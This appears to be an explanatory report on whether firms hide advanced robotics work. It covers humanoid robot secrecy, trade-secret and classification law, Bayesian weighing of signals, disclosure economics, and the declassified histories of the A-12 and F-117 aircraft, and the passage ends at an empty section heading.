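# Whether companies hide advanced robotics projects, and how unannounced work becomes visible

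## What a hidden robotics project is and what would count as evidence of one

A hidden robotics project is work on a robot, or on the software that runs one, that an organisation keeps at least partly secret by withholding something important from the public. Nearly every robot begins this way in a weak sense, since a product usually spends months or years inside a firm before anyone outside sees it. But some people suspect that a company already has a machine far better than anything shown publicly. A firm's hidden lead is the time by which its best unannounced system is ahead of the best public one, and the dispute is about how long such leads are. Most of the recent argument concerns humanoid robots, which are roughly human-shaped machines with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base.

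Outsiders may not know that a project exists (a secret of existence), or they may know of it but not know how the machine works (a secret of design) or how well it performs (a secret of capability).

Meta appears to have kept the existence of its humanoid team secret until the press heard of it. Bloomberg reported that the team was a new group inside Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division, according to nss magazine's *Why are robots becoming so human*. OpenAI also kept its robotics laboratory quiet before it became known. Tesla is open about developing its humanoid, Optimus, but keeps the design secret. In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company was hesitant to show the third version because competitors study each release frame by frame and copy it, as Stocktwits' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Cites Copycat Fear A Reason For Optimus Delay* reported. Tesla had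 promised in January to unveil the robot by the end of March.

Tesla's October 2024 event in California involved a secret of capability. Guests mingled with Optimus robots, and many came away impressed. Tech.co reported that a video then appeared in which one of the robots told a guest that a person was controlling it. This kind of remote control is called teleoperation, and companies also use it to collect training data. Tesla did not mention a weakness, whereas people who speculate about secret robots tend to assume that the hidden fact is always a strength.

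### The parts of a robot, and how well each can be hidden

A modern robot consists of a body, actuators, a control model and training data. The body is the frame, the outer shell and the cameras and other sensors, most of which are visible in a film of the robot. An actuator is the motor, gearing and sensors that move one joint. A film shows where the actuators sit and how fast they move the limbs, but little about how they work inside, though a buyer can take one apart. The control model is the software that turns camera images into movement. In many recent humanoids it is a vision-language-action model, which combines written instructions with live camera images, as NDTV's *Robots Pour Cocktails And Run Marathons, But Still Can't Multitask*, a syndicated report of June 2026, explains. Some firms add a world model, which learns from large amounts of video to predict what will happen next,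 such as how an object will shift when a hand squeezes it. Either kind of model is a file on a computer, so it can improve a great deal without changing how the robot looks.

The model is the easiest part of a robot to hide, but collecting its training data, the recordings from which it learns, is among the hardest work to hide because it takes people. Xinrui Bi of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot told a reporter that robots cannot yet run fully on their own at scale because there is too little data, and companies have set up cameras in homes and in an Indian textile workshop to collect more. Tesla collects some of its data in secret in Palo Alto, where dozens of workers repeat everyday movements hundreds of times. Business Insider still found out about the work, and Landymore relays its account in *Secret Elon Musk Lab Is Collecting Data on Every Human Activity*.

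### Who enforces the secrecy

Classified state programmes have the heaviest protection. In the United States the tightest arrangement is the special access programme, which restricts access more than is usual for information at the same classification level. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), officials may admit that an acknowledged programme exists, but its technologies, materials and techniques stay classified. They may not confirm to anyone without authorisation that an unacknowledged programme exists. The Secretary of Defense can also waive the usual reporting to Congress for selected unacknowledged programmes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, only eight senior members of the defence committees may then be told of the programme.

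These rules bind contractors as well as officials, and the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) restricts access to the smallest number of people that the work requires. A firm such as Lockheed, whose Skunk Works division designs classified aircraft, must therefore keep the government's secrets as well as its own. Under the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter, a person who wilfully passes national defence information to someone not entitled to it faces up to ten years in prison. Passing it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in a few circumstances, death, such as when the information directly concerned a major weapons system. A narrower offence of disclosing "classified information" deals with codes and communications intelligence, so a leak about a military robot would more naturally fall under the national defence provision.

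Under the American statute, published in full by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a trade secret can be almost any business or technical information, including designs, prototypes and code, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The owner can sue for damages and for an order to stop the misuse, and if the taking was wilful and malicious, the court may award up to twice that amount on top of the damages. Prosecutors can also bring charges, with a maximum of ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. An organisation can be fined up to $5 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. An employee who copies files may also break other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* gives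 the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as an example.

The statute allows reverse engineering and independent invention, so a competitor who studies Tesla's published film frame by frame appears to be doing nothing wrong. Tesla can limit this by publishing less film. A court also cannot use the statute to stop an engineer from taking another job merely because of what the engineer knows. Employees are not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

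A stealth start-up is a young company that withholds its product, and sometimes its name, until it chooses to launch. An ordinary unannounced product is the equivalent inside an established firm, where outsiders know the company and can often guess what it is working on. No special law protects either. Managers rely on confidentiality agreements with staff, suppliers and investors, and a person who talks risks dismissal or a suit for breach of contract, but risks prison only if the information was also a trade secret. This secrecy tends to end by itself, because a company that wants to sell a robot to the public must eventually show it, while a state that builds a machine for its own use does not have to.

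### Three views of how much firms hide

The boldest view is that some companies have a large hidden lead in robotics. Proponents argue that a company with a great advantage would gain by keeping quiet, that governments have kept whole aircraft secret, and that a lack of public proof is what good secrecy would produce. A popular version of the claim, an anonymous story about secret lifelike androids, resurfaced in July 2026. Its writer concedes that there is no credible evidence.

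Company executives sometimes encourage the same idea. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, said on an earnings call that people could easily mistake Optimus 3 for a human. Tesla had not yet shown the robot, so outsiders could not check the claim, and TechRadar's *It's an awesome robot, it looks like a human* describes such a robot as hard to imagine. The lifelike robots that the public can order are much more modest. Thompson (2026), in *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*, describes four models from the Las Vegas company Realbotix that are essentially armless torsos, with full bodies available at a higher price. These products are only weak evidence against hidden androids, since a firm sells what customers can afford and might build something better for itself.

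Others think that firms hide the details of their robotics projects but rarely the projects' existence. On this view, a serious robot programme needs money, staff and parts, and a company can't get them without too many outsiders learning of the project. It can still protect how the machine works. Musk's remarks come close to this position. *Elon Musk Says Optimus V3 Unveil To Be Closer To Robot's Production* reports that he sees some value in holding new technology back until it is close to production. He was much more open about the project itself. Electrek reported that he confirmed Tesla was building a second Optimus factory in Texas and expected production there to begin around summer 2027.

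The remaining view is that firms exaggerate more than they hide. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said at a Boston trade fair in May 2026 that most of the humanoids people see are either teleoperated or confined to very specific paths and chores, according to a story NDTV carried. The same story reports that 1X launched its household robot Neo in October 2025 as ready for consumers while a person off to the side steered it. Tesla's forecasts also fit this view. In January 2025 Musk expected the company to make about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and a year later he admitted that none was doing useful work in its factories, according to UNN's *Tesla again postponed the presentation of the Optimus V3 robot*.

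Matthieu's customers build robots, so he is well placed to know, and he has no obvious motive for talking the industry down. However, his remark covers only the robots that people see, so someone who believes in hidden leads can accept it and still argue that the better machines are elsewhere. The second and third views are compatible, because a firm can oversell the robot it shows on stage and conceal the design of the next one. The conflict is between exaggeration and a hidden lead in capability. A company that has a person steer its robot at its own launch might be keeping a better one back, but more probably it did not have one.

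### How to weigh a signal

To go further than "more probably" one needs a way of turning observations into degrees of belief. A signal is anything an outsider can observe that is more likely if a project exists than if it does not. The standard rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the project exists, as estimated before the signal, divided by the probability that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the project exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the project doesn't exist.

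Here is an example with invented numbers. An outsider thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain firm has a secret humanoid programme. If there is a programme, the firm will advertise for actuator engineers with probability 0.9. If there is none, it will do so with probability 0.1, for some unrelated reason. If the advert appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability rises to about 69%. If no advert appears, the ratio is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, so the odds fall to 1 to 36 and the probability to about 3%.

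The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. If the firm also makes cars, it may often need people who understand motors and gearing, so the advert might appear with probability 0.6 even without a robot. The ratio then drops to 1.5, and the advert raises the probability of a robot project to only 27%. The effect of finding no advert depends just as much on the inputs. The fall to 3% assumed that a real programme almost always advertises. If a secretive firm recruits through private contacts and would advertise only one time in five, the absence of an advert leaves the probability at about 18%, barely below where it began. Much of the disagreement over hidden leads is about how likely a real programme is to advertise, which depends on how quiet a large project can be.

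An advert for actuator engineers helps distinguish a firm with a robot programme from a firm without one, but it doesn't help distinguish an ordinary programme from one that has produced androids indistinguishable from people, because both would need the engineers. The likelihood ratio between those two kinds of programme is 1, so the advert doesn't change the odds.

The ratios for several signals can be multiplied together only if the signals are independent of one another, both when the project exists and when it doesn't. If two adverts each had a ratio of 9 and were independent in this way, the odds in the example would rise to 81 to 4, or 95%. If the second advert is a copy of the first on another website, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 69%. Most cases lie in between. Suppose one hiring drive produces both adverts, and once the first has appeared, the second follows with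 probability 0.95 if there is a robot and 0.8 if there is not. The second advert then multiplies the odds by about 1.2, which raises the probability from 69% to 73%. Similarly, UNN's account of the Optimus delay matches Electrek's almost sentence for sentence, so treating the two as separate confirmations counts one report twice.

### Why the known cases mislead

The historical record can help set prior odds by showing how many firms had secret projects and how long they kept them, but it includes only the secrets that came out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten firms begin secret projects in the same year. Six of the projects become public within two years, and four are still hidden after ten. A historian who collects the known cases will find an average disclosure lag (the time from a project's start to the first reliable public report) of less than two years, although the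 true average is more than four.

The error can also run the other way. A project that fails early may leave nothing to find, so the missing cases probably include many robots that never worked, along with any that were kept hidden because they worked so well. The record doesn't show the proportion of each. A whole category of projects can also be missing. According to The War Zone's *Special Access Programs and the Pentagon's Ecosystem of Secrecy*, the public did not know that "black programs" existed until the mid-1980s, so even a careful survey of American military secrecy in 1980 would have left them out.

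Declassified records help somewhat, since governments release some of them for reasons other than a leak. Surveys that ask firms directly what they keep secret also help somewhat. Neither gives a single trustworthy prior, so it is better to use a range. For prior odds between 1 to 20 and even, the invented advert, with its likelihood ratio of 9, gives a probability between 31% and 90%.

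## Why companies keep robotics work secret and why they show it

One way to narrow that range is to ask what a company would gain by hiding a good robot. If a firm with an outstanding machine would nearly always do better by showing it, a long hidden lead should be unlikely to begin with. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for company accounts and product quality, but the reasoning applies fairly well to robots.

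### Why silence looks like bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the basic argument, which economists call unravelling, in 1981. Suppose a firm has tested its robot and can either show the result or say nothing. It can't fake a result, showing one costs nothing, and outsiders know the firm has a result. The firm wants investors and other outsiders to value the company as highly as possible.

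Suppose also that the result is worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Outsiders who hear nothing might start by valuing the firm at the average, 50. A firm whose result is worth more than 50 then gains by showing it. Once outsiders realize this, they conclude that silent firms have results worth between 0 and 50, so they value them at 25. Firms with results worth between 25 and 50 now gain by showing them too, and the valuation of silent firms drops to 12.5. It keeps falling until only a firm with a worthless result has no reason to show it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied the idea to a salesman whose buyers expect any product information he withholds to be unfavourable.

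Real firms withhold a lot, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for them. It matters which one, because most of the ways the assumptions can fail lead firms to hide their poor results, and only a few lead them to hide their best.

### When showing a result helps rivals

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that showing a result is free. A disclosure can help competitors as well as impress investors, and economists call the resulting harm to the firm a proprietary cost. Keep the same range of results and let this cost be a fixed amount c. The firm then shows every result above some threshold x. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way. Showing its result brings x − c, while silence brings the average of all the results below x, which is x/2. So

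x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c

If the cost of showing a result, c, is 20, the threshold is 40, so firms show the top 60% of results and outsiders value a silent firm at 20. If c is 40, firms show only the top 20%. If c is 50, the threshold reaches 100 and no firm shows anything, because even a firm with the best possible result would keep only 50 after paying the cost, and outsiders value a silent firm at 50.

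Richardson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* that a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the threshold for disclosing. He also describes Verrecchia's later result that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms a firm more. By that reasoning, a company that has measured its robot's success rate over thousands of attempts is under more pressure to publish than one with a few promising runs.

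In this model, firms hide their weaker results, whereas people who believe in hidden leads expect them to hide their best. If showing a result costs 20, a firm stays silent only when its result is worth less than 40. A firm with a result of 100 would be worth 80 after showing it and 20 if it kept quiet. With a fixed cost, firms would hide the best result only if the cost were high enough to make them hide all the others too. In this example, it would have to be at least half of what the best result is worth.

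The cost may also fall over time, for instance as rivals work out the same method for themselves. Zhu, in lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper, points out that the threshold then falls too, and links this to delays in companies' financial reporting. In the example, if the cost drops from 50 to 45, the threshold drops from 100 to 90, and the top 10% of results appear first. If robot firms were only waiting for the cost to fall, one would expect their best work to come out before their middling work. This assumes that a firm decides afresh at each date instead of planning its announcements in advance.

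### What it would take to hide a breakthrough

A fixed cost of disclosure is not very realistic for a breakthrough, since rivals gain more by copying a great robot than a poor one. Suppose instead that the cost is a fraction k of the result's value, so that a firm showing a result worth v keeps (1 − k)v. In any group of silent firms with results spread evenly from zero to some maximum, silence brings each firm the group's average, which is half the maximum. If k is below one half, the firm with the best result keeps more than that by showing it, so it does. The next best firm then does the same, and eventually every firm shows its result. If k is above one half, even the firm with the best result gains more from silence, so no firm shows anything.

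When k is above one half, every firm would still show its result if outsiders took silence as proof that the result was worthless, because keeping a small part of the value is better than keeping none. But this outcome is fragile. If k is 0.8 and outsiders value a silent firm at just 1, firms with results below 5 keep quiet, since showing them would bring less than 1. Outsiders who notice this raise their valuation to 2.5, the average of those results, and then every firm with a result below 12.5 keeps quiet. The valuation keeps rising until all the firms are silent and it reaches 50.

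So a proportional cost hides everything or nothing, but the popular story about secret androids needs something narrower, in which companies show their respectable robots and hide the extraordinary ones. For that to happen, disclosure must cost an extraordinary result a larger share of its value. Suppose that showing a result is free up to 80, but that anything better gives away a trick so useful to rivals that the firm would lose the whole benefit. The top fifth of results then stay hidden, and outsiders can't tell the firms that have them from firms with failures. If t is the value that outsiders place on a silent firm, it must equal the average of the results below t and the results above 80:

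t = (t × t/2 + 20 × 90) / (t + 20), which gives t ≈ 43

Firms with results below 43 therefore say nothing and benefit from being grouped with silent firms that have breakthroughs. About 63 of every 100 firms are silent, and 20 of those 63 (32%) have a breakthrough, compared with 20% of all firms. A firm with a breakthrough is about 1.85 times as likely to be silent as a firm without one. This likelihood ratio is small for an example designed to produce hidden breakthroughs, and it would be zero with the fixed cost of 20.

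Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, note that the classical models treat a manager's private information and the cost of revealing it as separate. In their model, the more private information a manager has, the more it costs to reveal it.

Whether a real robot meets the condition depends on what rivals can learn from a demonstration. A film reveals much less about a robot's control model than about its body, so a company with a software breakthrough can show its robot folding unfamiliar clothes without revealing how the software is designed. Rivals learn that the task is possible, which might be enough to make them change direction or to help them raise money. Even so, a company seems to have more reason to hide a breakthrough in actuators than one in control models, even though a model is much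 easier to hide.

### Whether the other assumptions hold

If investors treat silence as bad news, firms with good results have a reason to reveal them. This process, called unravelling, depends on results that outsiders can check, and a film of a robot is weak proof because a person may be controlling it remotely. If investors distrust all such films, a firm with a real advance gains less by releasing one. It might wait for a customer's trial, or let visitors bring objects that the robot has never handled. Distrust can therefore delay good news, but probably not for years, because such a visit costs little compared with developing the robot.

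Outsiders must also know that the firm has something to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but stays silent about low quality. Buyers can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test, so sellers always withhold some information.

Suppose, in the robot example, that half of all firms have a result and half have none, that outsiders would value a firm known to have none at 50, and that disclosure is again free. Outsiders then value a silent firm at about 41, and every firm with a better result than that discloses it. If only one firm in ten has a result, that value rises to about 49, but firms still disclose the best results. Keeping a robot's existence secret therefore protects a company if the robot is disappointing, but a company with an excellent robot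 has no reason to keep quiet, because people who don't know about the robot give the company no credit for it.

For robotics, the weakest assumption is probably that the company needs to impress the public. A company with a profitable main business may not care for several years whether investors have noticed its robot. A start-up does need investors, but it can show them the robot privately under a confidentiality agreement. Those investors draw their own conclusions from anything the founders refuse to show, which pushes the founders to disclose more to them, but the public learns nothing. This is a realistic way for a good robot to stay hidden, and unlike the earlier examples, it doesn't depend on public disclosure doing the company enormous harm. The secrecy lasts until the company needs something it can't get in private, such as a large number of customers.

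### What firms report about secrecy

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports on a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. The laboratories typically protected the profits from their inventions in several ways at once, including patents, secrecy, getting to market before rivals, and strength in marketing and manufacturing. In most industries, they emphasized secrecy and early market entry most and patents least.

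More recent figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency that runs an annual survey of business research with the Census Bureau. Companies are legally required to respond, and their answers are confidential. The survey covers companies with at least ten employees in the United States, but its results exclude those that spend less than $50,000 on research. For the 2023 survey, NCSES sampled 46,000 companies, and 71% responded. NCSES asks about intellectual property only in even-numbered years.

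According to NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, 45.5% of firms that performed or paid for research in 2022 called trade secrets very important, while 28.1% said the same of utility patents, the ordinary patents on how an invention works. The data has no separate category for robot makers but includes several related industries.

| Type of company (2022) | Trade secrets "very important" | Utility patents "very important" |
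|---|---|---|
| All companies in the survey | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Machinery | 43.4% | 37.9% |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 35.1% | 33.9% |
| Computer and electronic products | 56.3% | 37.0% |
| Aerospace products and parts | 60.9% | 32.0% |
| Software publishers | 45.0% | 16.2% |

Makers of cars and machinery rate patents almost as highly as secrecy, while software publishers rate secrecy far above patents. One possible explanation is that secrecy protects a machine poorly once buyers can take it apart, whereas a company can let customers use its software without giving them the code. Another is that software may be harder to patent. A humanoid robot combines machinery and software, so these ratings suggest that its maker would patent the joints and keep the control model secret.

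The share of companies that consider trade secrets very important fell between 2018 and 2022, as did the share for utility patents. NCSES reported 51.7% for trade secrets and 31.3% for utility patents in 2018. Large companies value secrecy as well as small ones. In 2022 trade secrets were very important to 48.5% of companies with 10 to 19 employees and to 66.7% of those with 25,000 or more, although the second figure is rough because there are few companies of that size.

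Few American businesses in general use any formal intellectual property protection. NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by company size* covers about 4.9 million companies in 2021, of which 7.3% used trade secrets and 1.6% used utility patents. More of them, 13.9%, used agreements not to disclose information or not to compete, which a company can use even when it has no invention to protect.

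Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, analysed official survey data for 2008 to 2015 and likewise found that firms considered utility patents less important than trade secrets. But they also found that the 1.4% of firms that obtained patents accounted for 87% of spending on research and development. Since a patent publishes the invention, most research spending is by companies that publish at least some of their work. This is only weak evidence that a large robotics programme would leave a technical record, because a firm that patents its car parts could still patent nothing about its robot.

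The American National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) reports that many valuable inventions reach the market without a patent, so a missing patent is weak evidence that a firm has no invention. It also reports that companies take out some patents to block competitors or to bargain with them, so a patent is weak evidence that a firm plans a product.

There is less research on robotics specifically. *Breakthrough Technologies*, a WIPO study by Keisner, Raffo and Wunsch-Vincent (2015), notes that few earlier studies had looked at how innovation in robotics happens. The journal version, *Robotics* (2016), reports that firms often use secrecy to keep the profits from their innovations, but that open-source robotics platforms are increasingly used in the early stages of development, which lowers newcomers' initial costs.

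All of this work measures the secrecy of inventions, not whole projects. A manager can truthfully tell NCSES that trade secrets are very important even if the company advertises its robot on television and keeps only the gearing or training method secret. The surveys also don't cover how long firms keep their secrets or how good the secret technology is. They support the view that firms commonly hide designs, but they provide very little evidence about whether firms hide the existence of projects or are further ahead than they appear.

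### The pressures on a robot company

The most obvious reason for a robot company to hide its work is to prevent copying. Tesla's complaint about copycats concerns hardware, which secrecy protects mainly before it goes on sale. Musk's preference for waiting to show the robot until production is close therefore makes sense, since a rival who first sees it a month before it ships has less time to respond than one who sees it two years earlier. The laboratories in the 1994 survey likewise emphasized both secrecy and being early. But the benefit of waiting shrinks each time the launch slips, because competitors keep working.

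Customers can also require secrecy. A manufacturer testing humanoids may not want its competitors, or its own workers, to know which jobs it hopes to automate, so its contract can bar the robot maker from discussing a trial it would have liked to advertise. Such an agreement usually hides where the robot works and how well it performs there, but not the robot's existence. Military contracts can go further, since the government may forbid a contractor to admit that a programme exists.

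Companies also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. Musk would have had less to explain if he had made no forecast for Optimus in 2025. This is a good reason for silence, but it applies to robots that are behind schedule.

Humanoid robots take years of spending before they earn anything, so most young companies that build them must keep raising money, which gives them a reason to show their work. The National Science Board notes that new firms may seek patents partly because investors see them as valuable assets and as signs of future profit. A founder who files for this reason discloses some of the work to get funding. Founders can meet a handful of investors privately instead of seeking publicity, but this gets harder as they need larger sums and have to approach more people.

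Hiring is harder to do in private. An experienced engineer with several offers will want to know what the robot can do before joining, and a company that needs hundreds of people can't brief each candidate in confidence. Trials with customers are also hard to keep private when they involve the public. In a December 2016 article for WIPO's magazine, Keisner and colleagues already mentioned recent trials of humanoid robots in supermarkets, schools, hospitals and retirement homes. Shoppers and patients sign no confidentiality agreements, so a company running such trials has to accept that people will see its robot.

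A publicly traded company also has a motive to show good work, because in Milgrom's model good news about a firm's prospects always raises its share price, which appeals to managers who own shares. Managers can try to get the same effect by talking about a robot without showing it. Elluswamy's remark that people could mistake Optimus 3 for a human gave Tesla's competitors no footage to study. Under the unravelling argument, investors should give such a claim little weight, because a company with a mediocre robot could make it just as easily.

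These pressures vary a lot between companies. A start-up with eighteen months of cash can hardly afford to hide an excellent robot for five years. Meta can pay for its humanoid team out of advertising revenue, and Tesla can test robots in its own factories without asking an outside customer. If any company in commercial robotics has a long hidden lead, it is most likely a rich one like these. But these companies also employ many people who might talk, and they have other reasons to show their work, such as supporting their share price.

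### Stealth start-ups and published models

Recent stealth start-ups tended to go public once they had money and needed staff or customers. Genesis AI, which develops control models for robots, came out of stealth in July 2025 and announced $105 million in funding at the same time. Its investors had evidently seen enough to commit that sum before the public had heard of the company. Sunday Robotics, a Californian start-up, stayed quiet until November 2025, when it presented a wheeled household robot called Memo. By then it had collected recordings from hundreds of homes of people doing chores in special gloves.

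Sunday kept this work quiet for a time even though hundreds of households were involved, which suggests that many people can know a little about a project without the press taking much notice. But the secret didn't last many years, and the project turned out to be a robot for clearing tables and loading dishwashers, which is some way short of a convincing android.

Other firms have given away work they could have kept secret. In February 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence released the code and trained weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) for π0, a vision-language-action model. Nvidia released a humanoid control model, GR00T N1, the following month. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot has published a collection of more than a million recorded robot movements.

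Nvidia, AgiBot and Physical Intelligence each had something to gain from publishing their work. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so it benefits when more people build robots. AgiBot sells robots, and researchers who work with its data have a reason to buy them. Physical Intelligence can learn from outsiders who try its model on machines it doesn't own. The simple disclosure models leave out these benefits, which come from other people using the work and can outweigh the help that publication gives to rivals.

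Publishing a model also gives outsiders a minimum estimate of what a company can do. They can run the model themselves, which is much better evidence than a film. The company may be able to do more, because it may release an old model and keep a newer one private. Physical Intelligence first described π0 in October 2024, about three months before it released the weights, and its researchers kept working in between.

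## Classified aircraft and drones: what the declassified record shows

People who believe in large hidden technological leads point to secret military aircraft. Lockheed's Skunk Works built two of the best documented, the A-12 spy plane for the CIA and the F-117 stealth fighter, which radar has trouble detecting. Enough is now public about both to work out what outsiders knew and when, but they are a poor guide to secrets that never came out.

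### How the Skunk Works kept secrets

Lockheed at first told few people about the F-117. The workforce started with a core of about 75, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), and the Air Force's monitoring team had only six officers. Lockheed's workforce later grew to a few thousand, and some 500 other firms supplied parts. Each worker needed a security clearance, which took several months. While they waited, they worked in a large shop nicknamed the icebox, making parts that didn't reveal what Lockheed was building. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, said the clearance problem held the programme back.

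These compartments also kept parts of the government ignorant of each other's work. In 1974 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked aircraft makers for proposals for a small stealth fighter and did not invite Lockheed. The company had already cut the radar reflections of its CIA aircraft by a factor of about 100, but it was not allowed to say so. Its chief designer, Kelly Johnson, had to get a letter from the CIA before Lockheed could bid. Without that letter, Lockheed could have missed the chance to build the F-117.

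Keeping the A-12 secret took more elaborate methods. *Archangel* (Robarge, 2012), by the CIA's chief historian, describes how Air Force pilots transferred to CIA employment to fly it. Even the candidates' superior officers did not know what the selection was for, and the pilots' wives learned what their husbands had been doing only in June 1968, after the programme had ended. The aircraft was mostly titanium, which was scarce, so some of the metal had to come covertly from the Soviet Union, the country the A-12 was meant to spy on. Such purchases usually go through a front company, which hides the real buyer, but Robarge does not say who bought it.

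The CIA tested the A-12 at a secluded base in Nevada, which eventually held more than 1,800 people. The first aircraft was too secret to fly there and too large for a cargo plane, so it left the factory at night on a trailer, in a crate 35 feet wide. Crews removed road signs and trimmed trees to let it through. When a Greyhound bus scraped the crate of a later aircraft, project managers quickly paid nearly $5,000 for the damage so that no insurer or court would ask questions.

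The F-117 had its own remote base at Tonopah, also in Nevada. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) reports that new aircraft arrived there at night inside a larger plane. Staff flew in once a week, stayed four days and could not tell their families where they had been. In the early years, work often started an hour after sunset.

### The A-12

In August 1959 a panel from the Defense Department, the Air Force and the CIA chose Lockheed's design over one from Convair, partly because Lockheed had built the earlier U-2 spy plane on time and in secret. The CIA paid for four months of studies and then, in February 1960, signed a contract for 12 aircraft. A test pilot made the first short hop on 25 April 1962.

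At full speed, the A-12 had a turning radius of at least 86 miles, so test flights crossed large areas that the government did not control. After an A-12 crashed in May 1963, officials told the press that it was an F-105, an ordinary Air Force fighter. They traced the witnesses and made them sign secrecy agreements. Another A-12 crashed in July 1964 as it approached its own runway, and no news of the accident got out.

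Officials had been arguing since 1962 about whether to announce the aircraft. The Defense Department could not openly explain what the Air Force was spending on its own versions, while the CIA feared that any disclosure would help the Soviet Union prepare. By early 1964 the government expected the secret to get out and preferred to choose when to reveal it. Robarge gives several reasons why the case for an announcement had become stronger. More aircraft were flying more often, which raised the risk that a crash or a leak would expose them. Airline crews had seen the A-12 in flight. The editor of the trade magazine Aviation Week had indicated that he knew of highly secret work at the Skunk Works and would not let another publication print the story first. Soviet radar would be able to track the aircraft anyway, and the technology would be useful for a planned bomber and a supersonic airliner.

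On 29 February 1964 the White House announced an experimental aircraft called the A-11, which it described as a possible long-range interceptor. That name belonged to an earlier design that the CIA's advisers had rejected, and the aircraft the public saw was the Air Force's YF-12A, a fighter version of the A-12. The White House also said the aircraft was at Edwards Air Force Base in California, but none were there, so Lockheed rushed two over from the secret site. The aircraft were still hot enough when they reached their new hangar to set off the fire extinguishers.

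The A-12, its spying role and the CIA's part in the project stayed classified, although many people guessed that the CIA was involved. When an A-12 crashed in January 1967, the Air Force concealed the missing plane's identity by telling reporters it was an SR-71, a related aircraft that President Johnson had disclosed in July 1964. In September 2007 the CIA released hundreds of documents about the programme.

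The A-12 was far ahead of publicly known aircraft. In July 1963, when the official speed record was 1,665 miles per hour, an A-12 briefly reached three times the speed of sound, about 2,000 miles per hour. The White House announced the speed seven months later. An earlier test, in November 1962, had reached only a little over twice the speed of sound, so the aircraft had been secretly faster than the record for between seven and sixteen months. Robarge says that no piloted jet in service had matched the A-12 more than 40 years after its first flight, so the public knew about its lead for nearly all the time it lasted.

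Robarge also claims that the A-12's flight schedule correlates strongly with UFO reports in the early and middle 1960s, as the U-2's had in the 1950s. He cites another author for this and gives no figures, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern the flights explain. If he is right, many people saw a secret aircraft and misidentified it, and their reports were evidence that something unusual was flying but gave little information about what it was.

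### The F-117

Lockheed won the contract to develop the F-117 on 16 November 1978. The aircraft first flew on 18 June 1981 and entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 10 November 1988. On 21 April 1990 two of them flew to Nellis Air Force Base, where people outside the programme, including the pilots' families, saw the aircraft up close for the first time.

These dates make the secret look better kept than it was. *Cracks in the Black Dike* (Cunningham, 1991) traces the leaks. In August 1980, during a presidential election campaign, Aviation Week, the Washington Post and ABC News all reported that the United States was developing stealth aircraft. The Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, then confirmed the reports at a press conference, saying he wanted to create a "firebreak" against further leaks.

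A House committee did not believe Brown and concluded that the disclosure was political. It heard from an editor who had held back an article on stealth in 1978 at the Defense Department's request. In August 1980, a senior Pentagon official encouraged the editor to publish a version of it no later than the day before Brown's press conference. A retired admiral testified that President Carter had decided to leak the information so that he could announce the programme and take credit for it. The aide the admiral named as the leaker denied it in an affidavit but would not testify under oath. Carter said leaks were inevitable with thousands of workers involved.

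The Reagan administration said much less, but an aircraft that crashed outside military land still attracted attention. An F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, at about two in the morning on 11 July 1986 and started a brush fire that took about 16 hours to put out. The Air Force would not say what had crashed. The authorities kept firefighters away from the immediate site and banned low flights within five miles, which drew reporters. Within six weeks, newspapers had published the most accurate accounts of the aircraft up to that time. A second F-117 crashed in October 1987 on military land, where the authorities did not need such restrictions, and it attracted less attention.

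The Pentagon said in November 1988 that it was revealing the F-117 mainly because the aircraft needed to fly in daylight and train with other units. Unnamed defence officials added that the Air Force was about to show its new B-2 bomber. The Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years*, which called the F-117 "a poorly kept secret", also reported that production workers at Lockheed's plant had gone to court, alleging that dangerous chemicals were making them ill. According to Cunningham, reports the month before had indicated that officials were considering an announcement to avoid having the aircraft revealed through the workers' cases.

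Even then the Pentagon withheld the F-117's size, speed, materials and cost. It released one photograph, taken at an angle that hid much of the shape. Aviation Week's *From The Archives* recounts that less than six months later the magazine printed a telephoto picture that showed the whole outline. The picture was so grainy that some of the magazine's editors thought it unusable.

The F-117's development problems took longer to emerge, so secrecy protected the programme's reputation as well as its technology. Officers had presented the programme as a model of how to buy an aircraft, but by 1992 the Air Force had told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had risen by 53%, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the schedule had slipped by almost a year.

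### What the press got right and wrong

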